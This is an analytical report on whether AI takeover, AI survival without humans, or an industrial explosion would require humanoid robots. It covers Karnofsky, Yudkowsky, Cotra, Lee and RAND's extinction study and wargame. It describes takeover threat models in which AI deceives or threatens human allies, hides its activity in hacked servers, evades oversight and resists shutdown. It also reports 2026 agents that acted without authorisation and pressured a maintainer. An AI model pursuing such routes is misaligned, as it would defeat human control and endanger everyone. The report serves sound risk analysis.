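# Humanoid robots in AI forecasts: whether an AI takeover or an AI-driven transition needs physical robots

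## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot of roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, designed for places built for people. Forecasters of artificial intelligence disagree about how much these robots matter. Many expect AI systems to surpass people within years at cognitive work, meaning work that a person can do entirely through a computer. If robots still cannot do most manual work by then, some forecasters expect AI to remake the physical world, or seize power over it, soon afterwards anyway. Others expect decades of delay, because people or machines must still dig ore, lay cable and repair equipment.

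In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra uses that term for AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. By Cotra's account of the post that started their exchange, Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expects it to lack enough bodies to operate. The two could therefore agree about the next decade of AI software and still differ by some forty years. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use mostly because their software is poor, in which case better AI would make the existing bodies useful. Lee points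 to clumsy hands, energy use, breakdowns and the cost of repair.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from an institute that studies trends in AI, argues that this kind of dispute arises because forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to build. The newsletter cites Cotra's claim that a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Anyone who accepts that claim has little reason to count humanoid robots, since AI would soon move past them. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating AI research, but it thinks forecasters have largely not examined whether abundant intelligence would lead to finished machines within a couple of years.

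### Three outcomes

Forecasters who argue about whether AI "needs robots" often have different outcomes in mind. This report distinguishes three and uses the example of a power station to explain why.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Suppose an AI system has captured the government that runs the station, and the engineers now follow its orders. The AI system has control even though people still turn the valves. In the January 2026 essay that set out her idea of self-sufficiency, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while depending on people for key physical tasks. Robots could still make a takeover easier. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, observes that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure.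 Cotra goes further in another 2026 essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, writing that once every country relies on a fully automated military, taking over would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. She is arguing that robots would be enough for a takeover, which doesn't imply that AI must wait for them.

Now suppose that everyone at the station, and everyone else, is dead. AI surviving without humans would need a body of some kind, because parts eventually fail and software cannot replace them. If people had still been building and maintaining the power plants themselves, Cotra expects that the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy robots quickly enough to save the grid, though she allows that they might find some creative way out. So AI systems that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would also end their own existence. This constrains only AI systems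 that act to preserve themselves, and it does not apply to a takeover that leaves people alive and working.

The remaining outcome is that AI transforms physical production, so the economy produces buildings, machines and energy many times faster than it does now. Here people are alive and the station runs, and what matters is how many more stations the economy can add each year. The first gains may need no new robots. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to come first, with people doing physical work on instructions from an AI, which might speak to them through an earpiece and watch their work through a camera. Output would rise by a moderate factor and then level off, because the number of workers and their efficiency are both limited. Growth beyond that point depends on machines that take over the manual work, and more growth requires more of these machines.

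### Bodies and the human shape

In this report, embodiment means an AI system's control of machinery that acts on the physical world, whether or not the machinery looks human. An AI system is embodied in this sense if it controls a drone, a welding arm, a driverless lorry or the valves of a chemical plant. Most such machines already in production are not humanoid. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and about 16 million drones in 2025.

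An automated economy would also have little use for human-shaped machines in many of its jobs. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay from a 2026 series on automating physical work, matches the jobs in such an economy with suitable robot bodies. In a factory, robot arms would work at fixed stations while wheeled robots carried parts between them. Drones or four-legged robots would take instrument readings around a site, and something like a small demolition robot with interchangeable tools would do groundwork. Sensors and an AI that supplies the control signals would replace a crane driver. The essay also points out that a machine does not have to hold a hammer or a welding torch as a person does, because an engineer can mount the tool on it directly.

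Forecasters single out humanoids mainly because workplaces are already built for people. Stairs, ladders, access panels and hand tools suit a body of human size and reach, so a robot with the same proportions could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the site. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* finds this most relevant to installation, maintenance and repair, where jobs vary and the worker has to reach the fault through surroundings designed for humans. Forethought similarly argues that many early actuators, the machines that turn an AI's commands into motion, may be humanoid. It expects designers to drop the human shape later, because equipment and robots that don't have to suit people can be more efficient.

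Lee expects specialised robots to remain cheaper and more durable for most work, with each machine doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person doing the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot arm or unloading a self-driving truck. The number of robots could then soar while people stayed essential. Lee has another reason for watching humanoids, because if they took on a growing share of the work, he would read it as a sign that robots were starting to do the last few per cent too. Cotra, in her exchange with Lee, puts less weight on human shape. She would count any machine that reduced the number of people AI systems depend on, though she grants that replacing the last of those people might take full humanoids or something more exotic.

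How much the last few per cent of human labour matters depends on the outcome. A factory that needs one worker where it used to employ a hundred has transformed its production, but it still stops if nobody is left alive to do that job.

### Counting robots

Forecasts of robot numbers usually rest on a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If yearly output starts at *N* and doubles every *T* years, output after *t* years is *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*). For example, if output starts at 16,000 humanoids a year and doubles annually, it reaches about half a million a year after five years and roughly 16 million after ten, which is about the number of drones made in 2025.

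The result depends heavily on *T*, since the same ten doublings take five years if the doubling time is six months and thirty if it is three years. A forecaster also has to decide whether to extrapolate a past trend at all. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output has lately doubled about every six months, but they distrust the figure because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Cotra asked Lee whether one should simply extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth and falling costs become quite predictable once they are under way, but he did not think the same of durability. He gave the example of a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

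His example depends on the difference between output and stock. Output is the number of robots that factories make in a year, and stock is the number in working order at a given moment. Output adds to the stock, and robots that wear out reduce it. Industrial robots, most of them arms bolted to factory floors, are a real example. According to *Press Releases* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, and the number in operation rose by 9 per cent to 5 million. That is a gain of about 400,000, so roughly 200,000 of the new robots only replaced ones that had left service.

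Installations and stock can also have different doubling times. IFR reports that installations grew by 11 per cent in 2025, a rate at which the yearly number doubles in a little under seven years. The stock, growing at 9 per cent, doubles in about eight years. The stock's doubling time is not comparable with a doubling time for humanoid output, which is a yearly quantity.

The gap between output and stock could be enormous for humanoids. If annual output starts at 16,000 and doubles every year for ten years, factories will have made about 33 million robots, half of them in the final year. If all of them still work, the stock is 33 million. A steady stock equals yearly output multiplied by working life in years, so if each robot lasts a week and nobody can repair it, making 16 million a year keeps only about 315,000 working at any time. Making robots more durable can therefore add as many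 working robots as building new factories. The stock matters most for production and survival, because only working robots can do the work. For survival, the machines must also make their own replacements.

### Two feedback loops and what sets their pace

The fastest forecasts rely on two feedback loops. One is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a condition under which progress accelerates. Doubling the cumulative research effort must more than double the supply of automated research labour, so that each round produces more than enough labour for the next. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the productivity gains from automation have not reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it.

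In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Forethought expects this loop to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to make millions. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a shorter wait, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him. He thinks superintelligent AI would eventually be limited by its inability to act directly on the physical world, would then put heavy resources into robotics, and could have a robot economy within months, with converted car factories supplying much of the capacity.

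Whether robots delay a given outcome depends on whether they set its pace. A factor sets the pace of an outcome when it is a necessary input and grows more slowly than the others. For example, a project might need six months of design followed by six months of construction. If AI cuts the design work to a day, the project still takes just over six months, and speeding up design further saves less than a day. No improvement in design alone can make the project more than twice as fast.

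*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* discusses a general version of this result from growth economics, in which rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain overall growth while essential tasks lag behind. The lagging tasks make up a growing share of the cost until they determine the overall growth rate. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* applies the idea to physical work. It treats intelligence and physical work as complements, meaning that production needs both, and notes that robots and assembly equipment are not doubling in capability every six months. Research can face the same limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data, although how much this would slow them depends on the field.

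A sceptic about the need for humanoids can dispute either half of the definition. The input may be unnecessary, if a person with an earpiece, a different machine or a redesigned part can do the job, or it may not stay slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation of the other tasks advances quickly enough. For physical production, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* concludes that knowing which robots to build is probably not the bottleneck. An AI that can do remote work could probably also learn to operate machines, and engineers could improve the designs during a buildout that would take several years anyway.

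Cotra's position is close to this. In Planned Obsolescence, she names AI research and AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories, as the two domains likely to set the pace for all others. Once AI has fully taken over the research, she expects production to be limited mainly by how quickly AI can be put to work in enough places and enough actuators can be manufactured. Lee objects that good hands and durable joints must exist before anyone can manufacture them in quantity, and that nobody can say when they will. Cotra accepts that this needs checking, at least for the robot route, and in the exchange with Lee she asks for a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, to set beside the one for humanoid production.

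## Takeover scenarios in which AI acts through people and networks

Cotra and Lee care about robot hands because they want to know when AI could do without people. But AI might take over while it still relies on people, by using money, persuasion or threats to get them to do physical work. Several writers therefore think AI could seize power before anyone has built a useful humanoid.

These scenarios respond to a common objection. *Memetic Judo #2*, a guide to rebutting it, gives a typical version: strong AI is not very worrying as long as nobody puts it in a robot body, because it could do little damage over the internet and would probably not turn on the people it depends on to maintain its servers and power supply.

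### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues against the objection that AI would need physical bodies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside their motives and assumes, for the sake of argument, that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He assumes these systems can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, but not that they are superintelligent, meaning far beyond human ability.

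Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just finished training has the hardware to run an enormous number of copies. Using a framework from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes a system that arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train and needs 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing used to train it could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

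The number of copies depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Raising it tenfold without changing the training figure would cut the population to 30 million, which is still more than ten times the size of the US forces. He adds that using central estimates throughout would give a higher number than his, because the training figure would rise too.

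Karnofsky expects the copies to gain resources quickly. Each might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or trader. They could spend their earnings on more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Eventually they could number in the billions and have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

Karnofsky grants that people could still make things harder for the AI systems by switching off the servers. The AI systems would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without interference. Human allies could rent it for them. The AI systems might win these allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises to treat them well afterwards. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities would struggle to notice anything. Alternatively, the AI systems could exploit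 security holes in a company's own servers and make their activity look like ordinary work. If armies already used AI to operate drones, the AI systems might defend some territory outright or strike a deal with a government. Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger, because a single escaped copy could recruit a few people to rent computers and multiply from there.

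Karnofsky argues that AI without bodies could still be dangerous because it could recruit people, earn money and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He compares it to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as ours and growing fast, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we would be right to worry about them, so we should also worry about a large population of AI systems without bodies.

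This comparison is a good argument against the idea that an attacker has to be physically present, but it is weaker on maintenance. The people on the other planet have their own power stations and farms, while Karnofsky's AI systems run on electricity that their victims generate, at least until the headquarters can supply itself. By that stage, he expects people to have put AI in control of many robots and weapons, and he imagines the headquarters using manufacturing robots to build military equipment. He therefore argues that AI could *begin* a takeover without robots of its own. Whether it could finish one without them depends on its method, and he leaves several open, including taking control of other people's computers across the world.

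Karnofsky's argument also depends on the AI systems coordinating. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that arguments of this kind seem to assume a central strategy engine, which keeps an accurate model of the world and carries out plans based on it. Karnofsky thinks AI systems would have many ways to coordinate, such as emailing each other. He compares them to a population that mostly avoids doomed attacks on its government until it sees a real chance of winning. A revolt like that needs no central planner, but many revolts fail because the rebels distrust one another or act at different times. Copies of a single model might do better, since each could predict the others. But if many models with different aims are in use, the total number of copies is a poor guide to the size of any one side.

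### A few hands in a laboratory

The takeover scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), needs far fewer human helpers because he assumes a far more capable AI. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he claims that a sufficiently intelligent system would have little difficulty becoming overwhelmingly powerful and independent of human infrastructure. He says it would need only a moderately good channel for influencing the world to start.

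Yudkowsky's usual example is nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines. The AI gets internet access and orders custom-made biological materials from commercial laboratories. It then pays or persuades someone unaware of the AI to combine them. This produces a microscopic factory that builds better machinery, which copies itself until there is enough to kill everyone at once. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so he does not expect the actual plan to look like this. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical investigation of the scenario, he had been using a version of it for about ten years or more.

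Self-replication makes humanoids irrelevant on this route. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double their population in less than a day. Anything that doubles daily grows a billionfold in a month. Human hands would be needed only to make the first working unit, and no robot factory would have to scale up.

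Yudkowsky and Soares also cite algae as evidence that such machinery is possible. Living cells contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins of almost any design from genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers should be able to do better than nature, because evolution can only reach a design through small changes that are each useful. They cite the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of material an eighth of a millimetre wide. The example supports reasoning from physics to what is possible, but it also shows how long the engineering can take. More than sixty years later, by their own figures, the storage element of a memory card is larger than Feynman's speck and holds about a fifty-seventh as much. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed, but they expect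 AI to speed up the work considerably.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of the companion, says that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. It also says that an AI that wanted bodies could take over existing robots by hacking them or tricking their owners, and that companies might hand over fleets of robots voluntarily. It adds that the longer AI takes to become smart enough, the more robots there will be to take.

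### Designing without experiments

A person who follows the AI's instructions is enough only if those instructions are right. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that an AI could not learn to build nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, because the attempts would cost too much. His route therefore assumes an AI that can apply its skills to tasks far beyond any it has practised and learn most of what it needs from existing data and a few tests.

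He supports this partly with a point from information theory. One bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question the AI could not predict, can eliminate at most half of the probability the AI spreads over its hypotheses. Twenty ideal bits could single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, so in principle an AI could learn a lot from very little evidence. But a real experiment reaches this limit only if the AI asks exactly the right question and gets a clear answer.

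Yudkowsky also cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. However, a computer can simulate Go perfectly because its rules fully define it, while nobody has a fast and exact simulator for a new kind of molecular machine. His other example, AlphaFold 2, is more relevant to molecular design. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and AlphaFold 2 then did so with ordinary computers. It had learned from a large archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades. This supports the idea that old data can contain answers nobody has extracted yet, though people had to run experiments to produce that data.

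Critics think a machine of this kind would take years of laboratory work whether a person or an AI was in charge. Tom Reed objects more generally to the idea that AI systems working in isolation could become superhuman at everything. He expects systems that improve themselves against benchmarks inside a data centre to get better at the benchmarks without getting correspondingly better at tasks in the outside world. Superhuman ability in other fields would then come mainly from deploying them in those fields and collecting data there. A similar disagreement appears in the comments on a post in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI. One commenter suggests that an AI with a use for money could pay or persuade people "to be its hands as needed". The reply distinguishes thinking from physical experiments and gives the design of a new rocket as an example. People working for an AI could run experiments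 only at human speed.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting for experiments would slow an AI down, just as a project still takes time to build even if it can be designed almost instantly. But they argue that thinking can replace much of the testing. An AI could find the answer in earlier observations, invent a quicker test, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works if any of its ten best guesses is true. Engineers already do something like this with space probes, which they design with great care because they cannot keep launching new ones.

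Their other examples are better evidence for a shorter wait than for almost no wait. The Human Genome Project did most of its mapping in the last two years, using improved methods, and finished two years early, but it still took thirteen years. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and it was first tested on new data in 1919. A good enough reasoner could have accepted it at once, though, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Explaining old observations can be enough to justify believing a theory, but a self-replicating machine has to work, and one overlooked detail of its chemistry could stop it.

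Neither side can convincingly estimate the length of the delay, and Epoch AI complains about this kind of gap in forecasting. If the critics are right, the AI would need its laboratory workers for years instead of weeks and would have to give them many more tasks. This would make the AI more likely to get caught and give people more time to switch it off. The delay would not create a need for humanoids, though, because people can do laboratory work.

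### Killing everyone without nanotechnology

A LessWrong post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, considers what danger would remain if nanotechnology did not work and AI never became vastly smarter than people. Its premise is that many readers dismiss Yudkowsky's scenario because they think both nanotechnology and superintelligence are unlikely. Nanotechnology suits the scenario because an AI could develop it quickly and secretly, use it to strike everywhere at once, and then operate without human workers. Ordinary robots are more plausible, but an AI would have a harder time hiding them.

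In the alternative scenario, an AI first takes control of one country, perhaps as the adviser to a human figurehead or through a staged coup. It then uses that country to build robots and factories that can run without people. It attacks the rest of humanity with weapons of mass destruction and drones only after this buildup. The robots would probably include humanoids, which would be there to operate machinery designed for people rather than to fight. According to the post, chip factories are the main difficulty, and the buildup may take around a year.

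That estimate looks very optimistic, and the post gives no calculation for it. The post also says the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy while staying hidden. As a rough check, suppose this required a billion humanoids, starting from the about 16,000 made in 2025. The stock would have to double sixteen times, or once every three weeks or so to get there within a year. The post's argument still works if the buildup takes longer, but other countries would then have more time to notice and attack during what the post describes as the AI's most vulnerable period.

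The post separates takeover from survival, as Cotra does. An AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, but if no people were left, it would need machinery that runs without them, such as robots or nanotechnology.

### The argument that AI will need people

In the LessWrong thread *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, Kaj Sotala asked readers for arguments that AI would preserve humanity because people have something it cannot replace. He was preparing a survey, later published as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), and his section on this view was nearly empty. One of his few sources was Samuel Butler, who claimed in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce.

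Some of the suggestions would not protect many people. One commenter expects a superintelligence to study its own origins to understand the aliens it might meet, but it might learn enough from records, simulations or a small captive population. Another commenter had interviewed the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that dependencies are very hard to remove from any complex system. Vinge added that if all the machines failed, people would eventually build them again, which makes humanity a kind of backup. Humans could serve that purpose without being free or numerous.

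The best argument builds on Butler's worry about reproduction. Lee developed it in 2014, long before his exchange with Cotra, and *Electronic Design*, a trade magazine, quotes his version. Machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Robots that could build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be enormously complex, so they would need other robots to service them, and so on without end. Evolution avoided this regress by starting from the cell, which copies itself, but Lee saw nothing like a cell in robotics.

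The regress ends if a group of machines can together repair and rebuild every member. Human societies work this way, since surgeons operate on other surgeons. Lee's argument then reduces to a difficult practical question about how large and varied the group must be, given that it has to include chip factories and mines. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this question with a route that uses the self-replicating cell, which Lee said robots lacked.

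A better answer to the comforting conclusion is that an AI can need people and still rule them. One commenter in the thread notes that an AI's need for humans does not guarantee a good outcome. Depending on power-station workers would give an AI a reason to keep them alive, fed and at work, but no reason to let them vote and a strong reason to develop replacements. Another commenter asks whether an AI that needs people might kill them anyway, which could happen if it misjudged its dependence. Lee's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI could soon survive alone, but it doesn't give good reason to expect that people would stay in charge.

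In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would find people useful for almost nothing. They point out that teams of humans and chess programs now play worse than the programs alone, and that doctors using AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. These examples involve cognitive work, so they suggest that AI will stop needing our advice but are little help in predicting when it will stop needing people for physical work, such as replacing a failed electrical transformer.

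### Whose hands, and for how long

All of these routes need human hands at some stage. They differ in how many people must help and for how long.

| What needs hands | Whose hands | How long they must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the AI's computers running | Staff of data centres, power stations and chip factories | Until machines can replace them |
| Setting up Karnofsky's headquarters | Allies who rent property and servers | Until the site can defend and supply itself |
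| Making Yudkowsky's first replicating machine | One or a few laboratory workers | Weeks if the design works, perhaps years if it needs many tests |
| Building robots in a captured country | Much of that country's workforce | About a year in the LessWrong post, probably longer |
| Ruling without killing people | Most of the world's workforce | Indefinitely, or until robots replace them |

The AI starts with most of this cooperation. Power-station workers keep its servers running by doing their ordinary jobs, and they cannot refuse to help a takeover they don't know about. Recruiting a few extra people also looks feasible. Yudkowsky and Soares mention crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison, and chatbots that brought hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to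 win supporters. But people risk little by turning up to a parade or complaining online, whereas they could go to prison for helping an AI that the authorities are hunting, so these cases are weak evidence of how loyal people would be under pressure.

The hardest period for the AI would come once the takeover was no longer secret. Millions of workers would then have to keep working under an AI they knew to be hostile, and they could damage it by cutting off its electricity. But Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AI to become harder to replace as people hand it more decisions, so a strike against it might also stop hospitals and food supplies. Human rulers, who also depended on others for physical work, have held power for decades over populations that resented them.

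If Lee is right, an AI would have to rule this way for a long time. In his exchange with Cotra, he estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, and he does not think the prototype is close. Such an AI would gain a lot from better robots, and it would have captured the factories and engineers to build them.

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about how such a takeover could begin. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, acted on real outside computer systems without authorisation, so AI does not need a body to affect systems that other people own. One agent also tried to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared program. This was a crude version of the recruitment that Karnofsky describes.

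The incidents do not show an AI keeping control of anything. Breaking into a system takes hours or days, but ruling requires electricity, replacement parts and obedient workers for years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report as saying that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these requires a humanoid body, though resisting shutdown for long would depend on the people who run the power supply.

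## RAND's studies of extinction and of hijacked robots

An AI that rules through human workers has to keep them alive. In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the more extreme case in which an AI tries to kill everyone. The study tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer writes that he and his colleagues suspected people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

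The RAND researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. One convincing extinction scenario would refute their hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove much less, because they examined only three routes: nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (here, deliberately heating the planet).

### Three routes and their verdicts

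The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched them all. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. A lack of robots has little to do with this conclusion. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a press account that quotes the study at length, reports that the researchers expect an AI to reach nuclear weapons through computer systems or by deceiving the people who decide whether to use them.

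The researchers could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they would not rule it out. Vermeer is a little firmer in his own article, where he calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He thinks the main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them.

Geoengineering was the only route that the study called a "true extinction threat". Industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and some of them stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. An attacker who produced enough of them without the world noticing could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. The researchers accepted that this route might refute their hypothesis, although they could not say what part AI would play in it.

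These verdicts are the judgement of one scientist, one engineer and one mathematician. The team gave no probabilities, and Vermeer doubts that policymakers gain much from forecasts of extinction by 2100, which he says often fall between 0 and 10 per cent. The researchers also assumed a hypothetical AI with hostile aims, so their work does not address when such a system might exist. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build one, perhaps without meaning to.

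### Four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had four capabilities. It would have to make extinction its objective, gain control of key cyber-physical systems (machinery that computers operate), keep running without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and did not discover its plan in time.

An AI needs no machinery to have an objective, and it can deceive people through a screen. Controlling cyber-physical systems does involve machinery, but Vermeer's examples are the means of launching nuclear weapons and the infrastructure for making chemicals, neither of which is a humanoid robot. The study comes closest to describing a need for humanoids when it discusses pathogens. As quoted in The Sociable, it says an AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics" to do the physical work.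 Robots are therefore an alternative to human helpers even in this case, and a generally capable robot could have wheels or four arms instead of a human shape.

An AI would need much more to survive without people to maintain its infrastructure. The RAND researchers expect that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes, as Cotra does, that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too.

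Surviving without maintainers is still a lower requirement than Cotra's self-sufficiency, because an AI trying to cause human extinction needs to last only until the last people are dead. A protected data centre with its own power and a store of parts might keep it running for a while. If the AI used geoengineering, it might need even less time, because the gases would keep heating the planet after it stopped working. But people would probably notice the warming before it killed them, and the AI would have to keep them from stopping production of the gases. Vermeer's claim that every attempt needs all four capabilities therefore looks better supported for pathogens than for geoengineering.

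### Killing most people and killing everyone

Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If 4,000 were enough, the AI would have to kill more than 99.5 per cent of the survivors to get below that number. They would be the hardest people to reach, because the first attack would have spared mainly those who were immune, remote or in hiding.

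Robots matter far more for killing the survivors of the first attack than for the attack itself. Before an attack, an AI can use laboratories, factories and delivery firms whose staff don't know what they are contributing to. Afterwards, most of those people are dead, and the rest have every reason to refuse. The AI must still find the remaining communities, travel to them and kill the people there while its own power supply is failing. The researchers accept that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the robots may not have to find every survivor, but the outcome would then depend partly on luck.

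Robots that hunted survivors would not have to be humanoid. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) suspects that an advanced AI could already use drones to spread disease. Drones may be enough for the attack, but they cannot replace a failed electrical transformer, so the AI would still need other machines to keep itself and the drones running.

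The Observatory, a group concerned with risks to humanity's survival, mainly objects that Vermeer's team studied whether an AI could kill everyone rather than whether it could take control. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. When German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of 9 million surrendered, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI had that kind of control, it could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

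The example supports the claim that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. It is weaker evidence that an AI could take control without bodies, because German troops had already invaded the Netherlands and stayed to enforce the surrender. An AI would need its own means of enforcement. The Observatory suggests that it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people, and it criticises the RAND team for treating general-purpose robots as necessary in the pathogen scenario. As quoted, the study does allow for human help. But the objection about timing is a good one, because an AI that ruled first, as in the LessWrong scenario of a captured country, would not have to hunt survivors after the collapse of the economy that powered it.

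### Rehearsing a robot insurgency

RAND has also examined how a government might respond after an AI has seized control of machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied between runs, from one official among twelve players to a group made up entirely of officials.

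In the first turn, an unidentified attacker has struck computer-controlled machinery across the United States, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that autonomous AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

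During the first turn, the players could not settle who was behind the attack, and their preferred response depended on the answer. If it was China, they would regard the attack as an act of war and want to mobilise against a possible move in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they would want China's help locking down networks before the agents spread further. They thought doing both would be very hard.

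Learning the answer did not give the players a way to stop the agents. They wanted to shut down dangerous machines but didn't know which ones were vulnerable, or whether anyone could switch off only the riskiest systems. Private companies run many of these machines, and foreign manufacturers may have supplied them, so the government would need many firms to cooperate. Some players wanted shutdown switches physically built into the equipment. Axios lists kill switches among the safeguards researchers are working on, but a switch that stops an AI program will not necessarily stop a car or a pump that the program has already altered.

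In the two runs that considered public messaging, the players also disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought the government might have to ask people to destroy machines that could threaten them. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The exercise is better evidence about how prepared governments are than about how likely such an attack is. Its designers wrote the AI's success into the scenario, and many players judged an effective response nearly impossible partly because the agents had already spread so widely by the time play began. The exercise also shows that a robot insurgency can begin without an AI building robots. In the first turn, all the damage comes from machines that people had built and connected for their own purposes.

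### Machines that people have already connected

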